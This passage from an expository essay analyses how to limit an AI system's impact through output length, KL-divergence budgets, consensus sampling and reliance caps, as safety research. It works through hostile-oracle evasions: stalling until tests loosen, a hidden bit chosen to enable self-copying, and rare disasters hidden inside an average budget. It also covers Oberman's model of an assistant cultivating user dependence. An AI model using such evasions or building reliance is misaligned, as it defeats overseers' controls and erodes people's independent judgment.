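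Suppose a billion possible answers would meet the operators' goal, and a thousand of these are dangerous. If one answer in a million passes the hash test, about 1,000 of the billion should pass, and the chance that any dangerous one does is at most 0.1%. The oracle has to search much harder, but the operators can check the result easily. If the test is so strict that only about one of the billion passes, the oracle is in effect picking one of them at random.

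The method works only if dangerous answers are far rarer than acceptable ones, and Fischer admits that it isn't clear how strict the test should be in practice. If the oracle finds no answer, impatient operators may loosen the test and ask again, so a deceptive oracle could keep refusing to answer until the test lets a dangerous answer through. Fischer suggests comparing several oracles, but this fails if all sufficiently capable ones use the same trick.

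One commenter on the post argued that even one bit could be too much. The commenter imagined an oracle that plans a cure for cancer and can use exactly one bit of influence without anyone noticing. The plan needs a database, and the oracle can choose between two respectable products, MongoDB and PostgreSQL. According to the commenter, MongoDB shipped with default passwords, so choosing it would eventually let outsiders copy the oracle. The oracle picks MongoDB every time, and everyone who reads the plan approves it.

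Another participant replied that this would take far more than one bit. If two answers happen to pass the hash test, the oracle can choose between those two complete plans or give no answer, but it can't choose which decision inside a plan to control. In a plan with 1,000 decisions, picking the one that matters takes about ten bits, and making that decision takes further bits. The exchange ended in agreement, with a remark that measuring optimization in bits is "a lot more subtle than it appears at first sight".

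The reply's count is correct, but the commenter's worry remains. Suppose half of all acceptable plans use MongoDB and would lead to a leak. One random plan then has a 50% chance of leading to a leak. The chance that at least one plan would do so is 75% with two plans and 94% with four. If only one plan in a million led to a leak, two plans would raise the chance to just two in a million. The commenter had said that many neutral options are unsafe by default, so a little optimization adds a lot of risk. And if the operators asked only "MongoDB or PostgreSQL?", the answer would be one bit, and a hostile oracle could choose the leak every time.

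### Limiting KL divergence

Bostock's post *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* starts from the fact that the length of a text doesn't match the amount of choice in it. A doctor asks a powerful AI which of two drugs to give a patient. The answer needs only one bit, but the AI can give it much more easily in a dozen tokens than in one. With a vocabulary of 200,000, a dozen tokens could carry about 211 bits, so a length limit that allowed an ordinary sentence would also allow far more than the one bit needed.

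Bostock's solution is to run the powerful model beside a weaker one that people trust. Both models assign a probability to every possible next token. The system blends the two sets of probabilities, giving the powerful model as much weight as it can without letting the result drift too far from the trusted model. It measures the drift by KL divergence:

D(P‖Q) = the sum, over all outputs o, of P(o) × log2(P(o) / Q(o))

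Here P is the blended distribution and Q is the trusted model's distribution. If the trusted model would name each of the two drugs half the time, and the blend always names the first without changing the rest of the wording, the divergence is log2(1/0.5) = 1 bit, however many tokens the sentence takes. If the trusted model would name the first drug only a tenth of the time, the divergence is 3.3 bits. In a variation, the patient asks a trusted AI directly, and that AI needs only one bit from the powerful one to write its reply.

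The limit on the output also limits everything that follows from it, by the data-processing inequality. The joint divergence of the output and the future equals the divergence of the outputs plus the average divergence of the futures that follow each output. The second term is zero, because the same output has the same consequences whichever model wrote it. The joint divergence also equals the divergence of the futures plus the average divergence of the outputs that led to each future, which can't be negative. So the futures can't diverge by more than the outputs did. If the limit is K bits for every possible prompt, no later event can push the futures more than K bits from those the trusted model would have caused.

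Bostock tested the idea on a toy problem. One model learned to predict the next token in an artificial sequence, and another learned by trial and error to earn a reward that ranged from 0 to 5. Bostock calculated the highest reward that a blend of the two could reach for each amount of divergence from the predictor. This reward leveled off well below what the reward-trained model could earn, because the predictor assigned high probability to tokens that earned little. With an untrained model as the reference, the highest reward approached the reward-trained model's. The trained predictor allowed a higher reward when the permitted divergence was small, which Bostock couldn't explain. A confidently wrong reference can therefore limit a system's reward more than an untrained one, but an untrained reference can't guarantee safety, because nobody has reason to trust it.

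### Hard caps and average limits

A limit on KL divergence is a much weaker guarantee than a limit on each output, because KL divergence is an average. With a cap of k bits on each output, the system can give no output more than 2^k times the probability the trusted model gives it, so the total probability of harmful outputs is also at most 2^k times the trusted model's. A KL limit allows the system to match the trusted model except on rare occasions, when it can differ from it much more.

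Suppose the trusted model causes a disaster one time in a million. Under a hard cap of one bit, the chance is at most two in a million. Under a KL budget of one bit, the chance p can rise until

p × log2(p / 0.000001) + (1 − p) × log2((1 − p) / 0.999999) = 1

At p = 0.068, the first term is 0.068 × 16.05, or about 1.09, and the second is about −0.09. They sum to about 1, so a system can stay within the budget while causing a disaster about 6.8% of the time and behaving exactly like the trusted model the rest of the time.

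| Limit in bits | Highest chance of disaster, hard cap | Highest chance of disaster, KL budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 in a million | 0.86% |
| 1 | 2 in a million | 6.8% |
| 5 | 32 in a million | 29.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 55% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

Making the trusted model safer helps little. If its chance of disaster were one in a trillion, a one-bit KL budget would still allow a chance of about 3%. Bostock acknowledges that the bounds are very weak, and that security measures that work against the weaker model may fail against the stronger one.

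A commenter there made the same complaint and suggested a different rule, under which the powerful model could choose only among the trusted model's likeliest actions, up to a combined probability of 98%. The commenter reasoned that if the trusted model never had more than a 1% chance of taking a fatal action, the powerful model couldn't take it. The rule works when the trusted model has a few likely actions. If it has a hundred equally likely ones, the rule allows 98 of them, probably including the fatal one.

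*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) draws the same contrast more formally for copyright. It compares a model with a "safe" one that never saw a particular work. Under a hard cap of k bits, the model is provably at most 2^k times as likely as the safe one to produce something similar to that work. Under a KL limit, the proof also assumes that the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities nearly always stays close to its average, and the bound includes an added term for the exceptions. A hostile system would put its harmful outputs in those exceptions.

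A practical advantage of KL budgets is that the budget for a whole answer is the sum of the budgets for its tokens. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses this to keep large language models from reciting copyrighted books. At each token, the method blends a "risky" model trained on text regardless of license with a small "safe" model trained only on openly licensed text, and it carries any unused budget forward. In tests on six pairs of models, with prompts from 16 novels, it closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the risky and safe models, while the text stayed almost as fluent and accurate as before. In one pair, a safe model with 1.8 billion parameters constrained a risky one with 70 billion, and generation took about 1.1 times as long.

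The risky models in those tests had memorized the books but weren't trying to beat the limit. A model that was trying could exploit the carrying-forward rule. With a budget of 0.1 bits per token, a model that imitated the safe one for 400 tokens would have saved 40 bits, enough to produce a token that the safe model would choose one time in a trillion. He and colleagues show that their guarantee also extends to a worst-case measure, equivalent to a hard cap. But even a hard cap of 0.1 bits per token allows 50 bits over a 500-token answer, far more than the 20 bits at which a cap stops limiting a one-in-a-million disaster.

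### Choosing the trusted model

All these methods need a trustworthy reference, and *Embedded Agency* asks where one would come from. The usual choice is a model that predicts what people would write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) notes that developers already keep language models close to such a predictor when they train them with rewards. It finds that this kind of KL limit becomes unreliable for controlling an advanced agent when the reference is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person, meaning one that weighs many hypotheses about how that person behaves. This is plausible because a predictor that has never seen the person in a strange situation can't be sure what they would do, so it must leave some probability on bad actions. A capable agent could find or create such situations and take the bad actions while using little of its KL budget.

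*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes an algorithm that combines k models. It assumes that at least s of them are safe, but nobody needs to know which. The algorithm picks one of the models at random and draws an answer from it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give that answer, divided by the average over all k. If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after R rejections it gives no answer.

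In each attempt, the chance of returning a particular answer is at most the average chance that the s safe models would give it. Over R attempts, the chance is at most R times that average, so the method works like a hard cap of log2 R bits. Suppose two of three models each name a poison one time in a million and the third always names it. With R = 8, the chance that the method returns the poison is at most eight in a million, even if the operators don't know which model is unsafe.

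The method gives no answer when the models disagree too much, and for long texts they nearly always do. Two models that differ by a typical 0.1 bits per token differ by about 50 bits over 500 tokens, so the algorithm would reject almost everything they wrote. The method works much better for short answers, such as the number of a compound.

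## What people and machines do with a short output

Even a method that reduces a system's answer to one compound number does not determine what happens after somebody reads it. How much the possible outcomes differ depends on the machinery, money and people that respond to the output, and the counting bound does not include these factors.

### Switches, passwords and other people's resources

Eight characters picked at random from a set of 32 make a 40-bit password. Anyone who types it can spend the account owner's 30 years of savings through a payment network that thousands of engineers built. A random 40-bit string opens the account about one time in a trillion. The probability bound holds here, but it gives no protection against a system that knows the password.

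An output too short to specify a PIN can still help a thief. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits, and a 10-bit answer can narrow those values down to about ten. A thief who has the card and three tries before it locks then has about a 31% chance of getting in, compared with 0.03% without the answer. That is 1,024 times as likely, the largest increase the probability bound allows for ten bits.

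dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, studied locks in a toy world made of a single strip of bits, prompted by John Wentworth's question about how much one observed bit can be worth. In that world, a rule can let an agent set any number of further bits if its action begins with the right key. A limit on output would count those further bits, because the agent has to send them. It wouldn't count resources that are already behind the lock. A commenter on the post gave the example of the top player's account in an online game. The login details might be 40 bits, while the account's holdings represent about 1,000 bits of optimization, all of it the work of the previous owner.

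Readers of the post disagreed about who should get the credit in such cases. One commenter described a button that opens or closes many doors at once, and argued that its builders had done nearly all the optimizing. They had already reduced the possible futures to two, which left one bit for whoever presses the button. dr s emphasized the power of someone who has a bank password or the nuclear codes. That person can cause disproportionately large effects with very little information, because other people have already arranged the world to respond to it.

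The two answers use different comparison cases. Suppose a system flips a switch that opens all 1,000 cell doors in a prison. If a coin toss would otherwise have decided the switch, the doors would have opened half the time, and by the measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* the system has achieved one bit. If a separate coin toss would have decided each door, the chance of all of them opening would have been 1 in 2^1000, and the same act counts for 1,000 bits. The other 999 bits come from the builders' work in connecting every door to one switch, which the first comparison treats as given.

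Neither figure is much use to a prison governor deciding whether to let the system control the switch. The governor should compare the system with the guards who control it now. If the guards would open every door by mistake one day in a million, a hostile system that opens them today has made the escape a million times as likely, which is about 20 bits. Both sides of this comparison include the wiring, because it will be there whoever controls the switch. But a governor deciding whether to install the switch should compare it with 1,000 separate locks. In either case the governor also needs to know how dangerous the prisoners are, which the number of bits doesn't reflect.

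The commenter who brought up the game account also argued that login details are of little use to someone who knows nothing about the game, so the thief's existing knowledge should count as well. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* had already made this point in its conclusions. An agent has to know the rules of its world, and those rules, written out in full, take up more bits than the optimization they make possible. With one type of rule, the agent needs four addresses for every bit it controls. dr s doubted that this was a strict theorem, because a thief can steal a game account without having read the game's source code. Counting this knowledge doesn't help someone who relies on a short output, because the knowledge is inside the system and the limit applies only to what comes out.

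Limiting what an output can trigger is more useful than dividing credit for the outcome. If a bank caps transfers at $500 a day, a 40-bit password is worth at most $500 a day to a thief, however much is in the account.

### Outputs that run as programs

A short output can also be a program, and the computer that runs it then amplifies its effect. Turing machines are a good example because their programs are very short. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that works on an endless tape of symbols, here only 0 and 1. At each step it reads the symbol in front of it and follows the rule for that symbol and its current internal state. The rule either halts the machine or specifies which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next.

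A Turing machine with six states and two symbols has 12 rules. *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits* (Tromp, 2026) encodes each rule in five bits, with one for the symbol, one for the direction and three for the next state, so the whole machine takes 60 bits. A tighter encoding needs only 56 bits, because each rule has just 25 options (two symbols times two directions times six states, plus halting), which gives 25^12, or about 6 × 10^16, possible machines.

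Some of these machines run for an extraordinarily long time and then stop. The sixth busy beaver number, BB(6), is the largest number of steps that a six-state machine can take before halting when started on a tape of zeros. BB(5) is 47,176,870. In June 2025, the computer scientist Aaronson reported in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that the pseudonymous researcher mxdys had proved an enormous new lower bound for BB(6). That bound was still the record in November 2026, according to bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, a wiki page maintained by people who search for these machines.

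If A is a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below it, and B is a tower of A tens, then the record lower bound for BB(6) is larger than a tower of B tens. The bound from 2022 was a tower of 15 tens, and even that number has too many digits to write out with one on every atom in the cosmos (Quanta Magazine, 2025). A computer that had taken one step in every Planck time (about 5 × 10^-44 seconds) since the Big Bang would have completed about 10^61 steps, so no physical machine could run the record program to its end.

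Twelve rules are enough because the machine reuses its own results. Shawn Ligocki, another of the researchers, explained in a comment under Aaronson's post that the recent record holders all have the same structure. Each one computes a fast-growing function, checks the remainder after dividing the result by a small number, and either halts or feeds the result back into the function. The function is multiplication in the five-state champion and exponentiation in the 2022 machine. In the latest machine, the function builds towers of exponents.

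An engineer could read all 56 bits of such a program and still not know whether it would ever stop. At the end of October 2026, mxdys's list still had 1,303 six-state machines whose behavior nobody had settled. One machine, called Antihydra, halts only if a certain number sequence behaves in a particular way, and proving facts about sequences of that type is generally very hard.

This means that a program's length is almost no guide to how much it can do. That doesn't make these programs dangerous, because a machine that runs forever only uses electricity until somebody switches it off, and its tape isn't connected to anything.

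How much a short program can do depends heavily on the language. In lambda calculus, a minimal programming language from around 1928, Tromp gives a 49-bit program whose result is larger than Graham's number, which is vastly larger than the known lower bound for BB(6). Tromp raises the objection that anyone can invent a language in which the one-bit program "0" produces whatever number they like. He calls this cheating, but admits that nobody can define cheating formally. The distinction doesn't matter for safety, because a real computer may be set up this way. In the programming language C, the eight characters `main(){}` make a program that does nothing. The eight characters `rm -rf *`, typed at a Unix command line, delete nearly everything in the current folder, because the operating system already contains the code for deleting files.

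### Programs that can sense and act

Suppose the laboratory runs a 56-bit program that reads a thermometer once a minute and then opens or closes a valve on a reaction vessel. The counting bound still holds in the narrow sense. In a fixed state of the world, the program's text determines every later position of the valve, so the system's single choice of program can lead to at most 2^56 futures. But the program goes on setting the valve all day in response to temperatures that the system never saw, and it may set the valve differently for each possible series of readings.

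Whether 56 is the right number of bits depends on how the chemists estimated the harm rate. If they estimated how often a random program, connected to this thermometer and this valve, would cause an explosion, the multiplier is 2^56, or about 7 × 10^16, and the bound is useful only if their estimate is far below one in a million. If they estimated how often a random series of valve positions would cause an explosion, they have to count the bits in those positions, which is one bit a minute, or 1,440 a day. At a harm rate of one in a million, the bound then reaches 100% in 20 minutes.

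Counting at the valve and restricting what the valve can do is better. If a simple timer lets the program open the valve for one minute at most once a day, there are only 1,441 possible daily schedules (one for each minute, plus one in which the valve stays shut). That is about 10.5 bits a day, however clever the program is. Better still, the chemists might find that no sequence of valve positions could cause an explosion, and then they wouldn't need to count anything.

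The count also has to include whatever the program brings in from outside. A short instruction to download a file and run it may take fewer than 56 bits in a suitable language, but the file could be any length, and someone else could change it after the chemists approve the instruction. If the program can send questions to an AI system, that system's answers count too. If the chemists can't list everything the program can fetch, they should run it without a network connection.

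### Advice that changes how much people rely on it

People amplify an output by acting on it, and how readily they do so can change over time. Oberman's *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI system that can only give advice to a person who is always free to ignore it. The important quantity is ε, the share of the person's behavior that follows the advice. In the model, the advice itself changes this share, which most safety arguments treat as fixed.

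Oberman's example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking. A year later the driver follows every turn and couldn't work out the route alone. The driver still wants to go to the same places, but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

The model runs in rounds. In round t, x(t) is the state of the person's affairs and m(t) is the system's message. The next state has these probabilities:

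x(t+1) ~ (1 − ε(t)) × T0(· | x(t)) + ε(t) × D(· | x(t), m(t))

T0 gives the probabilities of what happens if the person does what they would have done anyway, and D gives the probabilities if they do what the message directs. With ε = 0.1, the person follows the advice one time in ten. Reliance then changes:

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ) × ε(t) + η(m(t)) × (1 − ε(t))

Here η (eta) is how strongly a message builds reliance, for example through flattery, and δ (delta) is how quickly reliance fades without such messages. The factor 1 − ε slows growth as reliance approaches 100%. If η is 0.01 and nothing fades, 100 reliance-building messages take ε from zero to about 63%. If reliance fades but every message builds it, ε approaches η/(η + δ), which is two-thirds when η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05.

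### When it pays to build reliance

In the model, the system's only objective is the person's approval, and it has no hostile intent. People who already rely on it rate the same answer higher. In each round, the system either answers as helpfully as it can or "cultivates" by sending a slightly less useful message that builds reliance. A cultivating message lowers immediate approval by c and raises ε. Each unit of ε adds α to the approval in every later round.

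Whether this pays depends on the system's patience, γ (gamma), which is how much it values approval in the next round relative to approval now. Starting from ε = 0 with no fading, one cultivating message costs c and gains αη in every later round. Those gains are worth αη × γ/(1 − γ) today, so cultivation pays when γ is greater than c/(αη + c). With fading, the threshold becomes

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

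Below the threshold, Oberman proves, the best policy is always to answer, and any existing reliance dies away. Above it, with no fading, the best policy is to cultivate at the start and stop once ε reaches

1 − c(1 − γ)/(αηγ)

after which further cultivation would cost more than it gained. With α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the patience threshold is about 0.909. A system with γ = 0.95 would cultivate for 64 rounds and stop with ε at about 47%. With γ = 0.99 it would go on for 229 rounds and reach about 90%. The system's reward is the same in both cases, and only its time horizon differs.

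The horizon can also be short because the relationship is short. Suppose the operators reset ε to zero at the end of every session, and γ is 0.95. In a 15-round session, a cultivating message in the first round raises approval by 0.01 in each of the 14 remaining rounds, a discounted total of 0.0973. This is less than the 0.1 lost by sending the message, so the system never cultivates. In a 16-round session, the discounted total is 0.1020, so cultivating in the first round is worthwhile.

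The change at 16 rounds is small because cultivation is worthwhile only in the first message, which raises ε to just 1%. In a 50-round session, the same calculation gives 27 cultivating messages and a final ε of about 24%. An evaluation that used 15-round sessions would find no cultivation, because the incentive first appears at 16 rounds, and a product that kept its memory for months could behave very differently.

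### Why limiting each message doesn't help

In each round of Oberman's example, the person chooses between a hard task they value and an easy one they don't. The system sends one of three messages, which is only about 1.58 bits. Two of the messages push toward the easy task, one with cultivation and one without, and the third recommends the hard task. A patient enough system can still bring ε close to 100%, and the value the person can guarantee themselves falls from 1 per round to 1 − ε.

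Checking each message for its effect doesn't help either. Oberman considers a rule that no message may shift the person's behavior by more than ε. Every message passes, because the person follows the advice only a fraction ε of the time. The checker certifies a small ε on the first day, but the system's messages then increase it. Oberman proves that a limit on the loss can't rule out a nearly total loss if it depends only on the starting value of ε and not on the time horizon.

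Growing reliance also raises the harm rate in the probability bound, as it does when the chemists stop testing the system's suggestions. If harm comes only from answers people follow, and the share they follow rises from 10% to 50%, the bound becomes five times as high. Adding up the bits over all rounds would account for this growth, but at 1.58 bits a round the total passes 20 bits in the 13th round, and the bound then no longer limits even a one-in-a-million risk.

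### Capping influence and wiping memory

Oberman examines two safeguards that the conversation can't change. The first is a cap that keeps ε below a fixed level. A laboratory might approximate this by having its chemists settle at least 95% of their decisions before anyone sees the system's advice. The second is a reset that returns ε to a fixed level after a set number of rounds.

A cap limits how much control the person can lose from any point onward. If each round is worth at most 1, the loss in guaranteed value is at most the cap divided by (1 − γ)^2, whatever the system does. With γ = 0.9, even a strict cap of 5% may allow a loss of up to 5 out of a possible 10. The bound is useful only if the cap is below 1 − γ, because one bad decision can affect every later round.

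A cap doesn't undo harm. In another of Oberman's examples, the person starts in a good state, and following a single piece of bad advice moves them permanently to a bad one. With a 5% cap and bad advice in every round, the chance that they are still in the good state after 50 rounds is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The loss counted from the first day stays within the cap's bound because discounting gives little weight to late losses, but the person almost certainly ends up in the bad state. For a laboratory whose worst outcome is a death, this permanent harm matters more than the bound on control. The system also still has a reason to try to raise ε while it is below the cap.

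A reset removes that reason if it comes within 15.6 rounds, the break-even point for a cultivating message in the example above. But it only changes the incentives of an approval-seeking system. A system that cultivates for some other reason can still raise ε from zero to about 77% within a 15-round session if the strongest message has η = 0.1. Like the cap, the reset doesn't undo past harm.

The result also assumes that the reset erases the reliance gained during the session. Wiping the assistant's memory may not do this in practice, because a driver who has stopped checking the route will probably still not check it tomorrow. If reliance carries over, the benefit of a cultivating message in later sessions can outweigh what the system gives up to send it, so the system again has a reason to send one.

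### The limits of Oberman's model

Oberman calls the equation for reliance a caricature. It reduces trust to a single number, although a person may trust an assistant about roads but not about medicine. The values of 0.01 and 0.1 in the example are illustrative, so the step from 15 to 16 rounds isn't a recommendation for the length of real sessions. For reliance that fades over time, Oberman proves where the system should answer, but has only computer calculations in four cases to show where it should cultivate.

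In the model, a person either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway. The model leaves out someone who learns from the advice and makes a different plan, such as a driver who sees an odd detour, guesses that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. Such a person can guarantee themselves at least as much as the person in the model. Oberman shows that the two are equally powerless when ε reaches 100%, but leaves open whether the position of the person who learns from the advice worsens steadily as ε approaches 100%.

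The model also assumes that people's goals stay the same, so it doesn't cover advice that changes them. It treats the cap as fixed from outside, although the people who enforce it may use the same assistant. Finally, it assumes that the person's abilities stay constant, but a driver who has followed directions for a year may have forgotten how to plan a route, and neither a cap nor a reset would bring that skill back.

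## Estimating how much the system can foresee

If a driver follows every direction an assistant gives, the assistant has great influence over where the car goes. But it can use that influence to reach a chosen destination only if it knows where the turns lead. If it picked turns blindly, the car would end up somewhere random.

An n-bit output lets a system choose among at most 2^n futures, and only if it can predict which output leads to which future. If it can't, its output serves its goals no better than a random one would. A checker who could show that the system has poor foresight could therefore allow a longer output.

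### Picking the best of 2^n options

A simple model shows how foresight and output length combine. Each of the 2^n possible outputs leads to an outcome with a numerical value, such as how toxic a compound turns out to be. These values are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The system has a forecast for each output, also normally distributed. The correlation between forecasts and true values is r, where 1 means the forecasts are perfect and 0 means they are worthless. The system gives the output with the highest forecast.

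When forecast and truth both follow bell curves, an option whose forecast is f standard deviations above average has a true value that averages r × f. Here f is the highest of 2^n forecasts, so

expected gain = r × M(2^n)

where M(N) is the expected maximum of N random draws from the bell curve. No simple exact formula for M exists, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares a dozen ways to compute it. The value is 0.56 for two draws, about 3.2 for 1,024 draws and about 4.9 for a million.

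| Output | Gain with perfect foresight (r = 1) | Gain with r = 0.5 | Gain with r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 5 bits | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| 10 bits | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| 20 bits | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.49 |

With r = 0.1, a system that picks from a million options (about 20 bits) gains less than a system with perfect foresight gains from a single yes/no choice. The weaker system would need about 26 bits to match that gain. Doubling r always doubles the gain, but going from 10 bits to 20 raises it by only half, because very high values on a bell curve are so rare that a much longer list of options adds little to the expected maximum.

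These gains are averages, and a checker usually cares more about rare disasters. Suppose a compound is lethal if its toxicity is more than four standard deviations above average, and about one compound in 32,000 is that toxic. A list of 2^20 compounds then contains about 33 lethal ones. A hostile system with perfect foresight names one of them almost every time. With r = 0.5 it succeeds about 3.7% of the time. With r = 0.1 it succeeds about 0.02% of the time, which is less than seven times the rate of a random pick, so its 20-bit output achieves under three bits of optimization.

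Each forecast from the system with r = 0.1 carries only about 0.007 bits of information about a compound's true value, but its forecasts for a million compounds carry about 7,600 bits in total. The system has to name a single compound, and it can't concentrate all that information on one.

The gain is measured in standard deviations of the options on the list. If all 1,024 compounds are slight variations on one harmless molecule, a gain of 3.2 standard deviations may be a trivial difference in toxicity.

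### When a few outcomes dominate

Extreme damage is often much more likely than a bell curve would predict. For example, one epidemic can kill more people than a thousand smaller outbreaks. If the chance that the damage exceeds x falls in proportion to 1/x², the expected worst case among N options grows as the square root of N, so it doubles with every two extra bits of output. Under this distribution, a system that has perfect foresight and picks the most damaging option causes about 1.3 times the average damage with one bit, 28 times with 10 bits and 900 times with 20.

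Weak foresight can also matter more when the damage distribution has a heavy tail. Suppose each extra standard deviation multiplies the damage by ten instead of adding a fixed amount, and the rest of the model stays the same. One bit with perfect foresight then causes about 1.9 times the average damage. This is close to the limit, because the probability bound also applies to damage and caps a one-bit output at twice the average. Twenty bits with r = 0.1 cause about 3.0 times the average, which reverses the ranking in the table. A checker who expects a few disasters to account for most of the harm should be less reassured by poor forecasts.

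Heavy tails in the forecasting errors can make a longer list less useful. Suppose one forecast in 10,000 is a mistake that puts an arbitrary compound at the top of the ranking, and the rest are perfect. With 1,024 compounds, there is about a 10% chance that the list contains such a mistake, and the system still gains about 2.9 standard deviations on average. With a million compounds, there are about a hundred mistakes, so the system always picks one of them and gains nothing. The longer list makes the system useless for both good and bad purposes, but it doesn't make it safe, because the compound it picks is as dangerous as one picked at random.

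### How much one observed bit is worth

The model represents foresight as a correlation, which suits a list of numerical scores. A more general approach is to measure the system's information about the state of the world in bits, and estimate how much that information can improve its results.

This takes two quantities from information theory. Entropy is the average uncertainty about something, in bits:

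H(X) = the sum, over all possible values x, of P(x) × log2(1 / P(x))

If the one poison on the laboratory's list is equally likely to be any of the 1,024 compounds, the entropy of its position X is 10 bits. Mutual information, I(X;C), is how much learning a clue C reduces uncertainty about X, on average. A clue that narrows the poison down to 64 compounds leaves 6 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 4 bits of information. A hostile system with this clue can do no better than pick one of the 64, so it succeeds one time in 64 instead of one time in 1,024. That is 4 bits of optimization, and the other 6 of its 10 output bits do not improve its odds.

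In 2000 the physicists Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a theorem of this kind for any controller, from a thermostat to an AI system. Their measure of success is how far the controller reduces the entropy of whatever it controls. A controller that holds a room at 20 degrees has replaced many possible temperatures with one. The theorem is

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

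Here X is the state before the controller acts, and C is its action. ΔH(closed) is the entropy reduction a controller achieves if it can observe the state, and ΔH(open) is the largest reduction any controller can achieve without observing it. Each bit of information about the state therefore allows at most one additional bit of entropy reduction.

A short proof takes one action at a time. In the states where the controller takes action c, it behaves exactly like a controller that always takes c without observing anything, so it can't lower the entropy within that group by more than ΔH(open). The same limit holds for the average over all actions. The average entropy afterward is the uncertainty of somebody who knows which action the controller took, and anybody who doesn't know is at least as uncertain. The remaining term is I(X;C), which is by definition the original uncertainty minus the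 uncertainty given the action.

In Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example, a controller can either flip a single bit or leave it alone. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a controller that can't see it has no way to reduce its entropy, because both values are still equally likely after a flip. A controller that sees the bit can flip it whenever it is 1, so the result is always 0. One bit of information has then removed one bit of entropy, the most the theorem allows. The controller needs the information because neither action turns both values into the same one. A controller that could set the bit to 0 regardless of its value wouldn't need to see it.

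An n-bit output limits the information term I(X;C) to n bits, because I(X;C) can't exceed the entropy of C, and a choice among 2^n outputs has at most n bits of entropy. Even if the system has read every file in the laboratory, its output can carry at most n bits of what it knows about the current state. For the same reason, a controller needs a continuing supply of bits to keep a chaotic system stable.

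However, "one bit buys one bit" is easy to misread, because one observed bit can lower the final entropy by more than one bit. Suppose a dish contains one of two strains of bacteria, with equal probability, and a laboratory has an antibiotic for each. The right antibiotic sterilizes the dish, but the wrong one leaves survivors, which mutate into one of 31 other strains, all equally likely. Without a test, the technician has to guess, and the entropy of the dish rises from 1 bit to about 3.5 bits. With a one-bit test, the technician can always sterilize the dish, so the final entropy is zero, about 3.5 bits lower than with a guess.

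This doesn't contradict the theorem, because ΔH(open) is the best result without observation from any starting point, including one in which the technician already knows the strain. From there, the entropy starts and stays at zero, so ΔH(open) is 0. The theorem then limits the reduction to 1 bit, which the test achieves. But a checker who compares a system with a blind one in the same situation can find a gain larger than the number of bits the system observed.

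### Information needed to reach a goal

Entropy is a poor measure of whether people get what they want. It depends only on how predictable the result is, and a treatment that kills every patient is as predictable as one that cures every patient. Some goals require unpredictability. A poker player who always raises with a particular hand is easy to beat, so a good player mixes raises, calls and folds with that hand.

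A generalization of the theorem from 2026 therefore replaces entropy with the distance to a goal. The goal is a probability distribution over results, and the distance is the KL divergence between this distribution and the distribution of actual results. If the goal is to succeed every time, the distance in a given state is log2(1/p), where p is the chance of success in that state.

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and an agent succeeds if it goes out with an umbrella when it's raining or without one when it isn't. Staying at home counts as failure. An agent that can't see the weather does best, by this measure, if it tosses a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella. It then succeeds half the time in either kind of weather, which is a distance of 1 bit. If an agent succeeds every day, the generalized theorem implies that its choices carry at least 1 bit of information about the weather.

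The relation between distance and information is only approximate when the agent sometimes fails. An agent that picks the wrong equipment 1% of the time has reduced the distance by 0.986 bits, but its choices carry only about 0.92 bits of information about the weather. The general theorem includes a correction term for this difference.

In this example, the entropy version does not detect that the successful agent looked out of the window. An agent that stays at home every day has a perfectly predictable result, so it removes all the entropy without observing anything.

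Since an n-bit output carries at most n bits about the state, a system can reach its goal every time only if the best blind strategy falls short of that goal by at most n bits. In the umbrella example, one bit is just enough. If the agent instead had to pick the right one of 1,000 outfits each day, it would fail on most days with a one-bit output, however good its weather forecasts were.

### The password counterexample

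The work on locks by dr s began with a question from John Wentworth, who had conjectured in 2023 that observing N more bits allows a system to perform at most N more bits of optimization. Wentworth measured optimization as engineers measure the capacity of a communication line. Somebody gives the system a randomly chosen goal, the system acts, and an onlooker sees only the result. The number of bits of optimization is the number of bits the onlooker can learn about the goal. If the system can achieve any goal it is given, the result reveals a lot about which goal that was.

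The conjecture holds for the flipped bit in Touchette and Lloyd's example. Without observation, the final bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the goal was, so the onlooker learns nothing about the goal. With observation, the system can produce a 0 or a 1 as instructed, so the onlooker learns one bit.

The conjecture fails for a password-protected communication line. The system sends a 50-bit guess at the password followed by a million-bit message, which gets through only if the guess is correct. A system that doesn't know the password has a 1 in 2^50 chance of guessing it, so on average it gets about a billionth of a bit through. A system that has observed the 50-bit password gets all million bits through, a gain 20,000 times the 50 bits the conjecture allows.

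Observing a single bit can let a system get about half a million more bits through. Suppose the line transmits a million-bit message only if its last bit matches a hidden bit. A system that can't see the hidden bit loses half its messages and gets about 500,000 bits through on average. If it can see the hidden bit, it sets the last bit to match and uses the other 999,999 freely.

Both examples need extremely long outputs, so a limit on output length rules them out. Once the hidden bits are fixed, the goal can affect the result only through the output, and an n-bit output can carry at most n bits of information. By Wentworth's measure, a system with an n-bit output therefore performs at most n bits of optimization. Observation can raise the amount from almost zero to n bits, but no further. With a 10-bit limit, the system's output would be too short to enter the password.

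This limit doesn't measure how valuable the n bits are. A 40-bit bank password, for example, can be worth someone's life savings.

### Joining foresight and output length

The probability bound compares the system with a random output. To isolate what foresight contributes, it helps to compare the system instead with the fixed output that would do best on average if the system had to choose before seeing anything about the current state.

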